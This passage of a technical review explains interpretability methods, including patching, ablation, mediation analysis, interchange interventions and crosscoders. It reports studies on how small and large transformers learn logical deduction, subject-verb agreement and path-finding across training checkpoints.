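A search in one direction can therefore miss most of a circuit. The meaning of a published score also depends on the direction used. Hong and colleagues put activations from the changed prompt into the original run, so a score near 1 in their work means that altering the head changed the answer.

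A component can be sufficient without carrying out the whole inference, because a late head's clean output already contains the results of the earlier components it read from. At the extreme, copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always scores 1 but doesn't show which components carried out the inference.

Ablation can test a component on a single prompt by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for examining reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. A drop in performance may therefore come mostly from giving later layers unusual input rather than from removing information. Mean ablation is less disruptive because it removes what varies between prompts and leaves what stays the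 same, such as a signal that the text is a logic problem. Both kinds of ablation remove everything that varies in the component's output, whereas patching can isolate the effect of one change in the prompt.

Other heads may also compensate when one is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment by McGrath and colleagues in which later components restored about 70 per cent of an ablated component's contribution. A head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would then seem to add only 0.9. Hong and colleagues had a related problem with Mistral-7B, whose heads share keys and values in groups of four. Patching one head could have little effect because the others in its group preserved the answer, so the researchers also patched whole groups and found more heads.

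A drop in accuracy after ablating selected heads needs to be compared with the drop after ablating random ones. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ablated heads chosen by their attention patterns and, as a control, the same number of other heads chosen at random. In Qwen3 models, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy much more. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply in both cases, so its drop is weak evidence that the selected heads have a special role in logic.

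### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis provides common terms for describing these experiments. Vig and colleagues explain it with the example of a drug that affects a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a head or neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

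Let $Y(q,m)$ be the logit difference when the prompt asks about $q$ but the head has the activation it would have for a question about $m$. With the invented numbers from above:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(E,E) - Y(C,C) = -2 - 3 = -5\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(E,C) - Y(C,C) = 2 - 3 = -1\\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(C,E) - Y(C,C) = 1 - 3 = -2
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect is the change that remains when the head is held at its old value. Here it is a fifth of the total effect, which is why restoring the head scored 0.8. The total effect equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects only if the two routes don't interact, although Hong and colleagues describe it as the sum without that condition. In this example the two effects sum to −3, and the remaining −2 of the total appears only when the head and the rest of the network change together. Vig and colleagues found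 that the effects roughly added up for gender bias in GPT-2, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model.

A head can have a large indirect effect without writing anything about the answer, because it may only supply information to later heads. Researchers test for this with path patching, in which they change what one component passes to one later component and leave its other connections alone. They can then tell whether a head acts on the output directly or only through another head, which ordinary patching can't distinguish.

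### Testing a proposed mechanism

Researchers can test a whole list of heads at once. Hong and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on the original prompts, let 13 heads work normally from the question onwards, and froze every other head at its activation from the changed prompt. The model kept about 94 per cent of its normal logit difference. When they froze all the heads, the logit difference was −1 times its normal value, so the model favoured the wrong answer as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

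This is good evidence that the 13 heads are sufficient together with all the MLPs, which the researchers left free to compute. Such a test does not show that a circuit is the smallest possible. Some heads work against the right answer, and leaving them out can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

An interchange intervention tests what a component represents. Geiger and colleagues start with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that it first adds the first two and stores the sum at a particular location. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 and replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

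For the logic problem, the hypothesised variable might be "the queried rule". In the base prompt, A is false, B and D are true, and the question is about E, so the proof starts with D. In a second prompt, A and D are true, B is false, and the question is about C, so the proof starts with A. Researchers copy the activation at the suspected location from the second prompt into the base prompt. If the location holds the queried rule, the model should apply "A or B implies C" to the facts of the base prompt and start with B. If the location holds the finished answer, the model should start with A, and if the location is irrelevant, it should still start with D. If the two prompts differed only in the question, the test couldn't separate the first two possibilities, because both would predict the same first step.

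*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term "counterfactual label" for the output that the hypothesis predicts after a swap, and treats a match between this label and the network's output as one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the share of swaps in which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged are weak tests, since a swap at an irrelevant location also leaves it unchanged.

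Geiger and colleagues applied the method to models that decide whether one English sentence entails another. The sentences contained many negations and words such as "every" and "some". A fine-tuned BERT model reached 88 per cent accuracy, and swaps showed that it partly followed an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46 per cent and showed no such structure.

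However, good accuracy doesn't guarantee a match. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every input correctly but fails some of the swaps. Such a failure may mean the hypothesis is wrong, or only that the researchers looked for the variable in the wrong place.

Palumbo and colleagues set a stricter standard for explanations of a whole model. The proposed algorithm must match the network's intermediate results when each component is tested separately and also when the algorithm runs from the beginning, because small errors can build up. Replacing parts of the network with the corresponding parts of the algorithm must also leave the output almost unchanged. They estimate the failure rate of each test on sample inputs, so a model that passes them all could still behave differently from the algorithm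 on unusual formulas.

### Problems the model gets wrong

Patching works best when the model answers both prompts correctly, since otherwise the difference between the two runs may be tiny or in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs in which a model got both prompts right. When the facts came first in the prompt, this left about 75 per cent of the pairs for Qwen3-8B but only 38 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 35 per cent for Mistral-7B. They acknowledge that their account explains successful reasoning but not errors.

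Some of the pairs kept for the weaker models, Llama and Mistral, are probably lucky guesses. The answers were "true" or "false", so a model that guessed at random on each prompt would get both right 25 per cent of the time. Including these pairs would make any mechanism harder to identify from the patching results. Keeping only pairs with two correct answers would also leave few to study at an early checkpoint, when the model still gets most problems wrong.

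## Comparing a model's internals across checkpoints

Researchers can repeat an ablation, a patch or a probe at every checkpoint and plot the results against training time. But the network changes between measurements, so the same test may measure different things at different checkpoints.

The attention heads that perform a task can change during training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked how Pythia models learn to match a verb to its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is". The one-billion-parameter model was 99 per cent accurate by step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, and 95 per cent accurate at the end. Early on, two heads carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb's position, but later a different head did. Someone who looked for the finished model's head at step 2,000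 would probably conclude that the mechanism hadn't formed yet, although the model was already nearly perfect at the task. The neurons that detect the subject's number were more stable. Of the 21 most important at step 18,000, 18 were still among the most important at the end.

Attention heads can join and leave a circuit during training while the circuit's algorithm stays much the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found this by examining how Pythia models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

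Very early in training, however, information from the same part of the prompt can hurt the model's performance instead of helping it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models go through a period of preferring the wrong name, "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32 per cent of the time. Replacing its activations at the second "John" with those from a prompt that had "Alice" there raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. In the finished model, the same patch lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33. A random vector of the same length had almost the same effects, so they came from removing the original information, not from inserting "Alice".

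Directions in the residual stream can change too. Suppose the activation at one checkpoint is (1, 0) when a letter is true and (−1, 0) when it is false. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates the two cases perfectly. If further training rotates these vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the later layers adjust to match, the model's answers stay the same, but the old probe outputs zero in both cases. A new probe trained at the later checkpoint would work perfectly, but it might rely on a different cue from the old one.

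Even a well-designed probe doesn't show when a model acquires an ability. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports that answers were weakly readable from a model's activations before the model could give them. Learning time also varied with the surface form of the problems. With the same architecture and curriculum, one form took 70 epochs to learn to a given depth and another took 13,055.

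### Measures of a whole layer

The simplest way around the rotation problem is to compare whole layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs that have similar activations at one checkpoint also have similar activations at another. Researchers run both checkpoints on the same inputs, put the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear version is

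$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a pure rotation leaves it at 1.

CKA largely ignores directions in which activations vary little, even if the model depends on them. Suppose a layer encodes the topic of a text and the truth value of a letter, and the topic accounts for ten times as much variance. If a later checkpoint keeps the topic but replaces the truth value, which the model needs for logic, with unrelated noise of the same size, CKA between the two checkpoints is still 100/101, or about 0.99.

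RankMe and stable rank describe one checkpoint at a time. They estimate how many directions a matrix effectively uses, based on its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure its size along perpendicular directions:

$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\quad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \mathrm{stable\ rank}=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

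In practice, RankMe adds a tiny constant to each $p_k$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Three equal singular values give 3 on both measures. Singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a RankMe of 2.8 and a stable rank of 1.5, because stable rank squares the values, which gives the largest more influence. RankMe applies to activations, so it depends on the choice of inputs. Researchers often compute stable rank from a weight matrix, and the result then doesn't depend on which inputs they choose.

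Neither measure depends on what the directions encode. If a model stopped using a direction to track truth values and used it for punctuation instead, both measures could stay the same. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, computed a similar entropy-based rank for six layers in each of seven models. The rank was lower at the final checkpoint than at the earliest in 36 of the 42 cases. Training therefore tends to concentrate activations in fewer directions, but we can't infer from this whether a model has learned anything in particular.

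### The local learning coefficient

A different measure looks at the weights and asks how precisely training has had to set them. The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the current loss. The coefficient measures how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter:

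$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

A model with one weight $w$ and loss $w^2$ has a loss below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ shrinks this interval by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. For the flatter loss $w^4$, $\lambda$ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A higher coefficient therefore means that the weights need to be specified more exactly.

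Nobody can compute the volume directly for a transformer, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling perturbed weights $w$ around the current weights $w^*$ and measuring how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured the local learning coefficient of single heads by perturbing one head's weights and holding the rest fixed. Their model, trained on ordinary text, had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. When a clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types the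 researchers had assigned by examining what each head did. In the second layer, induction heads had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common token sequences. This makes sense, since a simple copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

Measuring the loss on a different kind of text can reveal more differences between heads. The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the training text, but on computer code one had a clearly higher coefficient. Ablations supported this difference by showing that the head with the higher coefficient mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

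One first-layer head changed its role during training. At step 8,500, ablating it mainly hurt the prediction of certain common sequences, but by step 50,000 it hurt the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks. Path patching suggested that first-layer heads of this type had begun to supply information to a second-layer head that matches nested brackets.

The coefficient can flag such a change, but it took ablation and patching to find out what the head was doing. The estimates are also uncertain because the theory assumes the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the values are accurate and only expect the ordering of heads to be right.

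### Masking activations

Bernas and colleagues test whether the model uses what a layer contains, which none of the measures above does. They remove most of a layer's activation and check whether the model's predictions stay the same. At each checkpoint, they break the activations into a sum of candidate directions, using standard methods such as singular value decomposition. They then give each direction a mask value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), rebuild the activation from what remains, and run the later layers on it. An optimiser searches for a mask that keeps as little as possible while preserving some target.

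They studied three Pythia models, OLMo-1B and three models that read text in both directions, each at eight checkpoints and six layers. The result depended heavily on the target:

| Mask chosen to preserve | Share of the candidate directions kept | Error in the activation | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73% | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| A prediction read directly from the layer | 83% | 0.27 | 0.5 |
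| The model's own prediction | 7% | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| The final checkpoint's activation | 29% | 1.01 | 2.7 |

The figures are medians across models. An error of 1 is as large as the error from replacing every activation with the average activation. When the researchers tried to preserve only the model's own prediction, they could discard nearly all of the variation in the activation and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. This is a serious problem for measures like CKA, which weight directions by how much they vary. But the experiment used one token position per text, so later layers may have recovered some of the missing information from other positions.

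Bernas and colleagues show how the sufficient masks change over training. In the Pythia models, masking disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints, while in one of the bidirectional models it disturbed them less. The study doesn't date concepts, although the paper's title suggests a way of doing so. Dating a concept would require setting a standard for how well behaviour must survive, following the same direction across checkpoints, and finding the first checkpoint that meets the standard. Bernas and colleagues say explicitly that they do none of this. The masks also preserved ordinary token prediction rather than logical reasoning.

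### A shared dictionary of features

To follow one feature through training, researchers need to recognise it at each checkpoint. They often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which researchers interpret by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. But training a new autoencoder for each checkpoint would produce a different dictionary each time, and their entries might not correspond.

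A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints. For each token, let $x_c$ be the activation at checkpoint $c$. The crosscoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, $f$, and uses it to reconstruct each of them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\mathrm{enc}}x_c+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_c\|x_c-\hat x_c\|^2+\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\|W^c_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|$$

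ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The strength $f_i$ of feature $i$ is the same for every checkpoint, but its vector $W^c_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ can differ, so a feature can change direction between checkpoints and still be the same entry. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each active feature in proportion to the length of its vector, which pushes the vector towards zero at any checkpoint where it doesn't improve reconstruction.

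The lengths therefore give a rough date. With two checkpoints, researchers divide the length at the later one by the sum of both lengths. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, the result is 0.9, so the feature belongs mainly to the later checkpoint. However, a feature can be present without affecting the task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore date features by their effects. They estimate how much the gap between the log probabilities of the right and wrong answers would change if the feature were set to zero. This is the feature's indirect effect, IE, and its share at checkpoint $c$ is

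$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{c}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

They applied the method to Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, with 16,384 features from the middle layer of each. The task was again subject-verb agreement. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent after 128 million training tokens to over 90 per cent after 4 billion, then stayed level. Its features kept changing after that, as these examples show:

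| Feature, as interpreted by the researchers | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tended to respond to particular words or fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period. In BLOOM, features shared across languages gradually replaced features for single languages, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

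These dates are coarse. The preposition feature became important somewhere between 4 and 286 billion tokens, and a crosscoder with only these checkpoints can't narrow that down. Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints partly by the cosine similarity of activations, which, unlike CKA, treats a rotation as a change. RelIE also discards the sign of the effect. A feature that hurts at one checkpoint and helps by the same amount at the next gets the same shares as one that helps by that amount at both, and Dahiya and Blondin's reversal shows that this can matter in practice. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients instead of ablating each feature, which they acknowledge doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

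### Testing the same hypothesis at every checkpoint

If researchers already have a hypothesis about the algorithm, they can run interchange interventions at every checkpoint and plot the accuracy. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this for a task built from logical operations, adding one to a binary number. For a number with bits $b_1\dots b_n$, the hypothesised algorithm computes three things for each position $k$ of the output:

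$$B_k=b_k,\qquad C_k=b_{k+1}\wedge\dots\wedge b_n,\qquad Y_k=B_k\oplus C_k$$

$B_k$ copies the input bit. $C_k$ is the carry, which is 1 if every bit to the right is 1 (and always 1 at the last position). The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two", so a carry flips the input bit. For 1011, the carries are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the output is 1100.

To find where the network stores the carry, Lu and colleagues search for a direction $r$, a vector of length one, in the activations at a chosen component. They then replace only the part of the base input's activation that lies along $r$ with the corresponding part from a source input:

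$$\tilde h=h_{\mathrm{base}}+r\,(r\cdot h_{\mathrm{source}}-r\cdot h_{\mathrm{base}})$$

If the direction $r$ encodes the carry, changing the activation along $r$ should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. A new direction is fitted at each checkpoint, so the comparison still works if the representation rotates during training. Chance is 0.5 because each variable has two values.

A two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, trained on half of all 16-bit numbers, got every training example right by about step 1,800 but still failed on new numbers. Interchange accuracy for the worst of the three variables stayed close to chance (at most 0.56) until around step 12,500. It then rose quickly and passed 0.95 by about step 18,600, when the model also became almost perfectly accurate on new numbers. The copied bit reached alignment first (around step 14,500), followed by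 the carry (16,000) and the output (17,200), the order in which the algorithm needs them.

The controls make this result persuasive. When the researchers replaced "exactly one" with "and" or "or" in the hypothesis, accuracy for the output variable fell to 0.52 and 0.54, close to the 0.50 of an untrained network. Probes on the trained network reached at least 0.97 accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave interchange accuracies of only 0.68 to 0.82. A probe can evidently find a direction that predicts a variable well but isn't quite the one the network uses.

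Lu and colleagues chose the best component for each variable in the finished model and used it for all earlier checkpoints, so the curve would not show the carry if it had first formed in a different component. They confirmed the choice only for checkpoints after the model had generalised. The task is much narrower than logical reasoning in a language model, since the network learns one fixed Boolean function and never has to apply rules given in a prompt.

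### From coincidence to causation

Researchers often infer that a component produces an ability because the two appear at the same time in training. But models improve at many things at once, particularly early in training, so plenty of unrelated components will appear at about the same time as any given ability. Course material from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, therefore goes too far in describing a circuit as "likely necessary" if it forms when the capability emerges.

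Repeating the run with other random seeds gives only limited evidence that a component contributes to an ability. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, so the timing isn't an accident of one seed. But even if an ability reliably appeared at the same point, the heads and the ability could still be separate results of the same training procedure.

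Changing a checkpoint directly gives better evidence. Dahiya and Blondin identified a head that lowers the logit of the repeated name in the finished model. In the 160-million-parameter model, that head gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the repeated name during the early period of wrong answers. In three Pythia models, they copied the corresponding head's final weights into the early checkpoint. This recovered 35 to 68 per cent of the models' eventual improvement in logit difference. The undeveloped head was therefore a substantial cause of the early errors, but not the only one. The experiment doesn't establish that the models would have learned the task later, or never, if that head hadn't developed.

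To establish that, researchers have to intervene in training itself and see whether the ability appears earlier, later or not at all. Lu and colleagues came close. Interchange accuracy for the worst variable ended at 0.53 when they trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and at 0.61 when they used one layer instead of two. Both changes largely prevented the complete algorithm from forming, so they are stronger evidence about its causes than a curve from one normal run. But neither change isolates a single operation, such as the carry, because weight decay acts on every weight in the network and removing a layer removes much more than one operation.

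A more targeted experiment on logic would suppress only one kind of component throughout training, such as heads that copy the right-hand side of a matching rule. A control run would suppress the same number of other heads. If the model learned chaining late only in the first run, those heads would very probably be part of how it learns chaining. If it learned chaining at the usual time in both runs, the heads might be irrelevant, or others might have taken their place, as happened with subject-verb agreement in Pythia even though nothing was suppressed.

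## Circuits learned by small transformers trained only on deduction

Researchers can follow a whole deduction through a model with only two attention heads and no MLPs. Maltoni and Ferrara trained such a model on their five-rule task, in which the model reads five shuffled rules and decides whether a query such as A → F follows from them.

The program that generates the problems first makes one whose query doesn't follow. It picks seven different letters in order, builds a chain of five rules from the first six, and breaks the chain by replacing one end of one rule with the seventh letter. There are 20 × 19 × … × 14 ways to pick the letters (about 391 million), ten ways to break the chain and 120 orders for the rules, hence the total of about 469 billion problems. To make a problem whose query does follow, the program changes only the end of the query. The same five rules can go with either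 answer, so a model can't determine the answer from the rules alone.

### Tracing one problem

The model has two layers with one attention head each, and 144,384 parameters in total. Maltoni and Ferrara trained it on 3,072 problems with written reasoning chains. It then solved another 1,024 problems almost without error. They counted an answer as correct only if every token was right.

Suppose the rules are C → D, A → B, B → C, E → F and D → E, and the query is A → F. The model should write A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E, E → F and then a 1 for "follows". If a chain is shorter, the model fills the remaining places with blanks.

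The model first copies A from the query, and then has to complete "A →". The first-layer head has copied the left-hand letter of each rule onto the right-hand letter, so the position of B in "A → B" also holds a record of A. The same head copies the A that the model has just written onto the arrow after it. The second-layer head matches the A at this arrow to the record of A at B, and copies B. This is an induction head that skips over the arrow.

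After a comma, the model has to start the next rule. The first-layer head copies B onto the comma, and the second-layer head searches for a rule that begins with B and copies its first letter. Since B is already at the comma, the search presumably serves to check whether the chain continues. If no rule begins with B, the model should write a blank. The second-layer head also has to avoid matching the B at the end of "A → B", which is easy in this format because left-hand letters always occupy the same positions in the prompt.

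These two steps alternate until the model has written E → F. To reach the verdict, the first-layer head copies F from the query to the last position. The second-layer head then checks whether F is on the right-hand side of any rule in the written chain. It must attend to all five places because the chain can end at any of them.

On 4,096 new problems, the second-layer head gave an average of 99.2 per cent of its attention to the expected position when completing a rule, and 99.8 per cent when starting the next one. Maltoni and Ferrara didn't support this with interventions, which would be a serious gap if the model were large. But the model has only two heads, so the information has few other routes, and the account is quite convincing.

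Training didn't reliably produce this circuit. Only about 20 per cent of runs converged within 250 epochs, compared with 80 per cent for a larger model with six layers and eight heads per layer. The converged runs that Maltoni and Ferrara examined worked largely the same way.

Checkpoints from one run show that the parts formed in sequence. Accuracy on complete answers jumped to 20 per cent around epoch 30, when the model could complete and chain rules, but only near the start of a chain. It jumped to nearly 60 per cent around epoch 50, when the model wrote every chain correctly but gave the right verdict only 54.7 per cent of the time because the final check hadn't formed. Scoring only the verdicts at this stage would have suggested that the model had learned almost nothing. Accuracy on complete answers jumped again around epoch 65, to nearly 100 per cent.

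### Finding a path inside the layers

When a model writes out its chain, each step is a single lookup. Maltoni and Ferrara took a second task from an earlier study, one that makes the model do most of the computation before it writes anything. The prompt lists the 15 links of a binary tree in random order, followed by a target leaf and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the leaf.

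Suppose the root is node 4, with children 8 and 13, and the path to leaf 9 is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. To choose between 8 and 13, the model has to find which branch leads to 9. The easy method is to start at 9 and go up, because every node has only one parent. But the model has to reach the top before it can output its first step.

The two-layer model reached only 54 per cent on this task after 50 epochs. When Maltoni and Ferrara asked for the path from leaf to root instead, the same kind of model reached 99.7 per cent after two epochs. The trees are no simpler in the second version, so the difficulty must come from the steps the model has to take before it writes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) supports this by proving that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in both directions if it writes suitable intermediate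 steps.

A six-layer model with MLPs learned the root-to-leaf version with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Its method was already known from *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, in which Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with one head per layer and found that it climbs the tree one level per layer.

The first layer records each node's parent at the node's own position and copies the target leaf to the end of the prompt. In each later layer, a head at that final position looks up the current node and copies its parent. In the example, layer 2 finds 5, layer 3 finds 2, layer 4 finds 8 and layer 5 finds 4. A six-layer model has five layers after the first, so it can follow five links this way.

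Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by swapping outputs between trees. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two links above the target, swapping its output between two trees that have the same node there should not affect the model's answer. They made the corresponding swaps in the other layers too. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links, which is much stronger evidence for this explanation than attention patterns are.

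On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Replacing the activations at those positions had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect at five, and a clear effect on longer paths. The last two layers add a rule of thumb that raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves. So the model follows a proper algorithm on short paths but relies partly on a rule of thumb on long ones, although it solved 99.7 per cent of new trees. Nobody has worked out exactly how it joins the partial paths.

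Maltoni and Ferrara confirmed these findings after correcting the data. In the original trees, any child whose parent was off the main path had a higher number than its parent, a pattern a model could exploit.

### Written steps as a curriculum

The flaw in the numbering mattered more when Maltoni and Ferrara no longer had the model write out the path. They deleted one link from each tree and asked only whether the leaf could still be reached. The six-layer model scored 80 to 90 per cent with the flawed numbering, but only 50 to 60 per cent after they fixed it. On the five-rule task, the same approach led to memorisation.

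Six layers are enough in principle for a five-step chain, so the difficulty seems to be in learning the method rather than in the number of layers. Longer training might have changed the result, since some models begin to generalise long after memorising their training data (grokking).

But the model that writes paths also has to solve the whole problem before its first step, and the training data doesn't show how. Maltoni and Ferrara attribute its success to the mix of easy and hard problems in every written path. Near the end of a path, the next node is close to the leaf and takes only one or two lookups to find. The model can learn these steps first and extend the same method to earlier ones. Training on easy problems before hard ones is called curriculum learning, and here the model gets a curriculum without anyone sorting the data.

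The order of learning fits this explanation. After one epoch, the model was much more accurate on nodes near the leaf, but by epoch 10 the difference had mostly disappeared. It also learned short paths first. At epoch 2, paths of medium length were the hardest, probably because trees with very long paths have few branches to choose between. This doesn't prove that the easy steps were necessary. A direct test would be to train the same model on only the first step of each path. If it still learned, the curriculum explanation would be wrong.

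A later experiment gives better evidence that written steps help a model reason without them. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained models on Horn rules both to answer directly and to write out a chain. They restricted attention so that the model couldn't use the written chain when answering directly, which meant the chains could only help by changing the weights. Adding the chains to training still raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 19 percentage points on problems from a different sampling method. Vompa and Tammet think the two tasks share basic operations, an explanation that is compatible with a curriculum effect but distinct from it.

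### A model that checks every case

In 2024, about two years before Maltoni and Ferrara's work, Palumbo and colleagues trained a 2-SAT solver that doesn't chain rules. Its training formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. Each clause joins two variables, or their negations, with "or", and the model has to decide whether any assignment of truth values makes all ten clauses true. It was right on 99.76 per cent of new formulas.

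The first of its two layers parses the formula, gathering the two halves of each clause at the position of the second half. The MLP in the second layer then evaluates the formula. Only 34 of its neurons matter, and each responds mainly to formulas that are true under certain assignments. One neuron might activate if the formula is true when the first, second and fifth variables are true and the other two are false. A single strongly active neuron is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable". In effect, the model checks all 32 rows of a truth table at once.

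This method is correct, but it works only because there are so few variables; twenty would need more than a million rows. Much faster algorithms exist for this type of formula, but the model didn't learn one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how well a similar model would handle larger formulas.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested their explanation and found that it predicted the model's answers better than it predicted which neurons would be active. In the simpler version of the explanation, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if the formula is true under any of them. This version mispredicted which neurons would be active for up to 31 per cent of formulas, compared with 18 per cent for a more complicated version based on decision trees. But substituting the simpler version for the corresponding part of the model changed at most 0.3 per cent of the model's answers,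 while substituting the more complicated one changed up to 1.3 per cent.

### Why depth limits implicit chaining

Suppose A is true and the rules are "A → B" and "A and B → C". A model that derives one fact after another can apply only the first rule in its first layer, because it hasn't derived B yet. It can't apply the second rule until the next layer. If each layer can look up information once, a proof of depth $\delta$ needs at least $\delta$ layers. Adding attention heads to a layer doesn't help, because they all read the same incomplete state.

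Merging neighbouring rules in pairs, as in the earlier example of A → E, needs only about $\log_2 \delta$ layers. But Vompa and Tammet point out that when rules have several conditions, the number of conditions in a merged rule can grow quickly. If every rule has three, a merged rule that spans two steps can have nine, and one that spans four steps can have 81. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every Horn problem directly.

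The order of the rules matters too, because most language models process text from left to right and can combine a rule only with what came before it. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer model solved every three-step chain but only 46 per cent of four-step chains and 25 per cent of five-step chains. The paper's analysis predicts that three layers can handle four steps only when the facts come in a suitable order.

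Vompa and Tammet's models avoid this problem by reading the rules in both directions. They also receive labels that mark each token as a fact, a condition or a conclusion, which ordinary language models don't get. Training used rule-priority problems (random rules first, answers computed afterwards) with up to 30 letters and proofs of up to six steps. On five-step problems, with guessing at 50 per cent, the models scored as follows:

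| Layers | One condition per rule | Two conditions | Three conditions | Label-priority problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| 4 | 92% | 80% | 65% | 58% |
| 8 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 69% |

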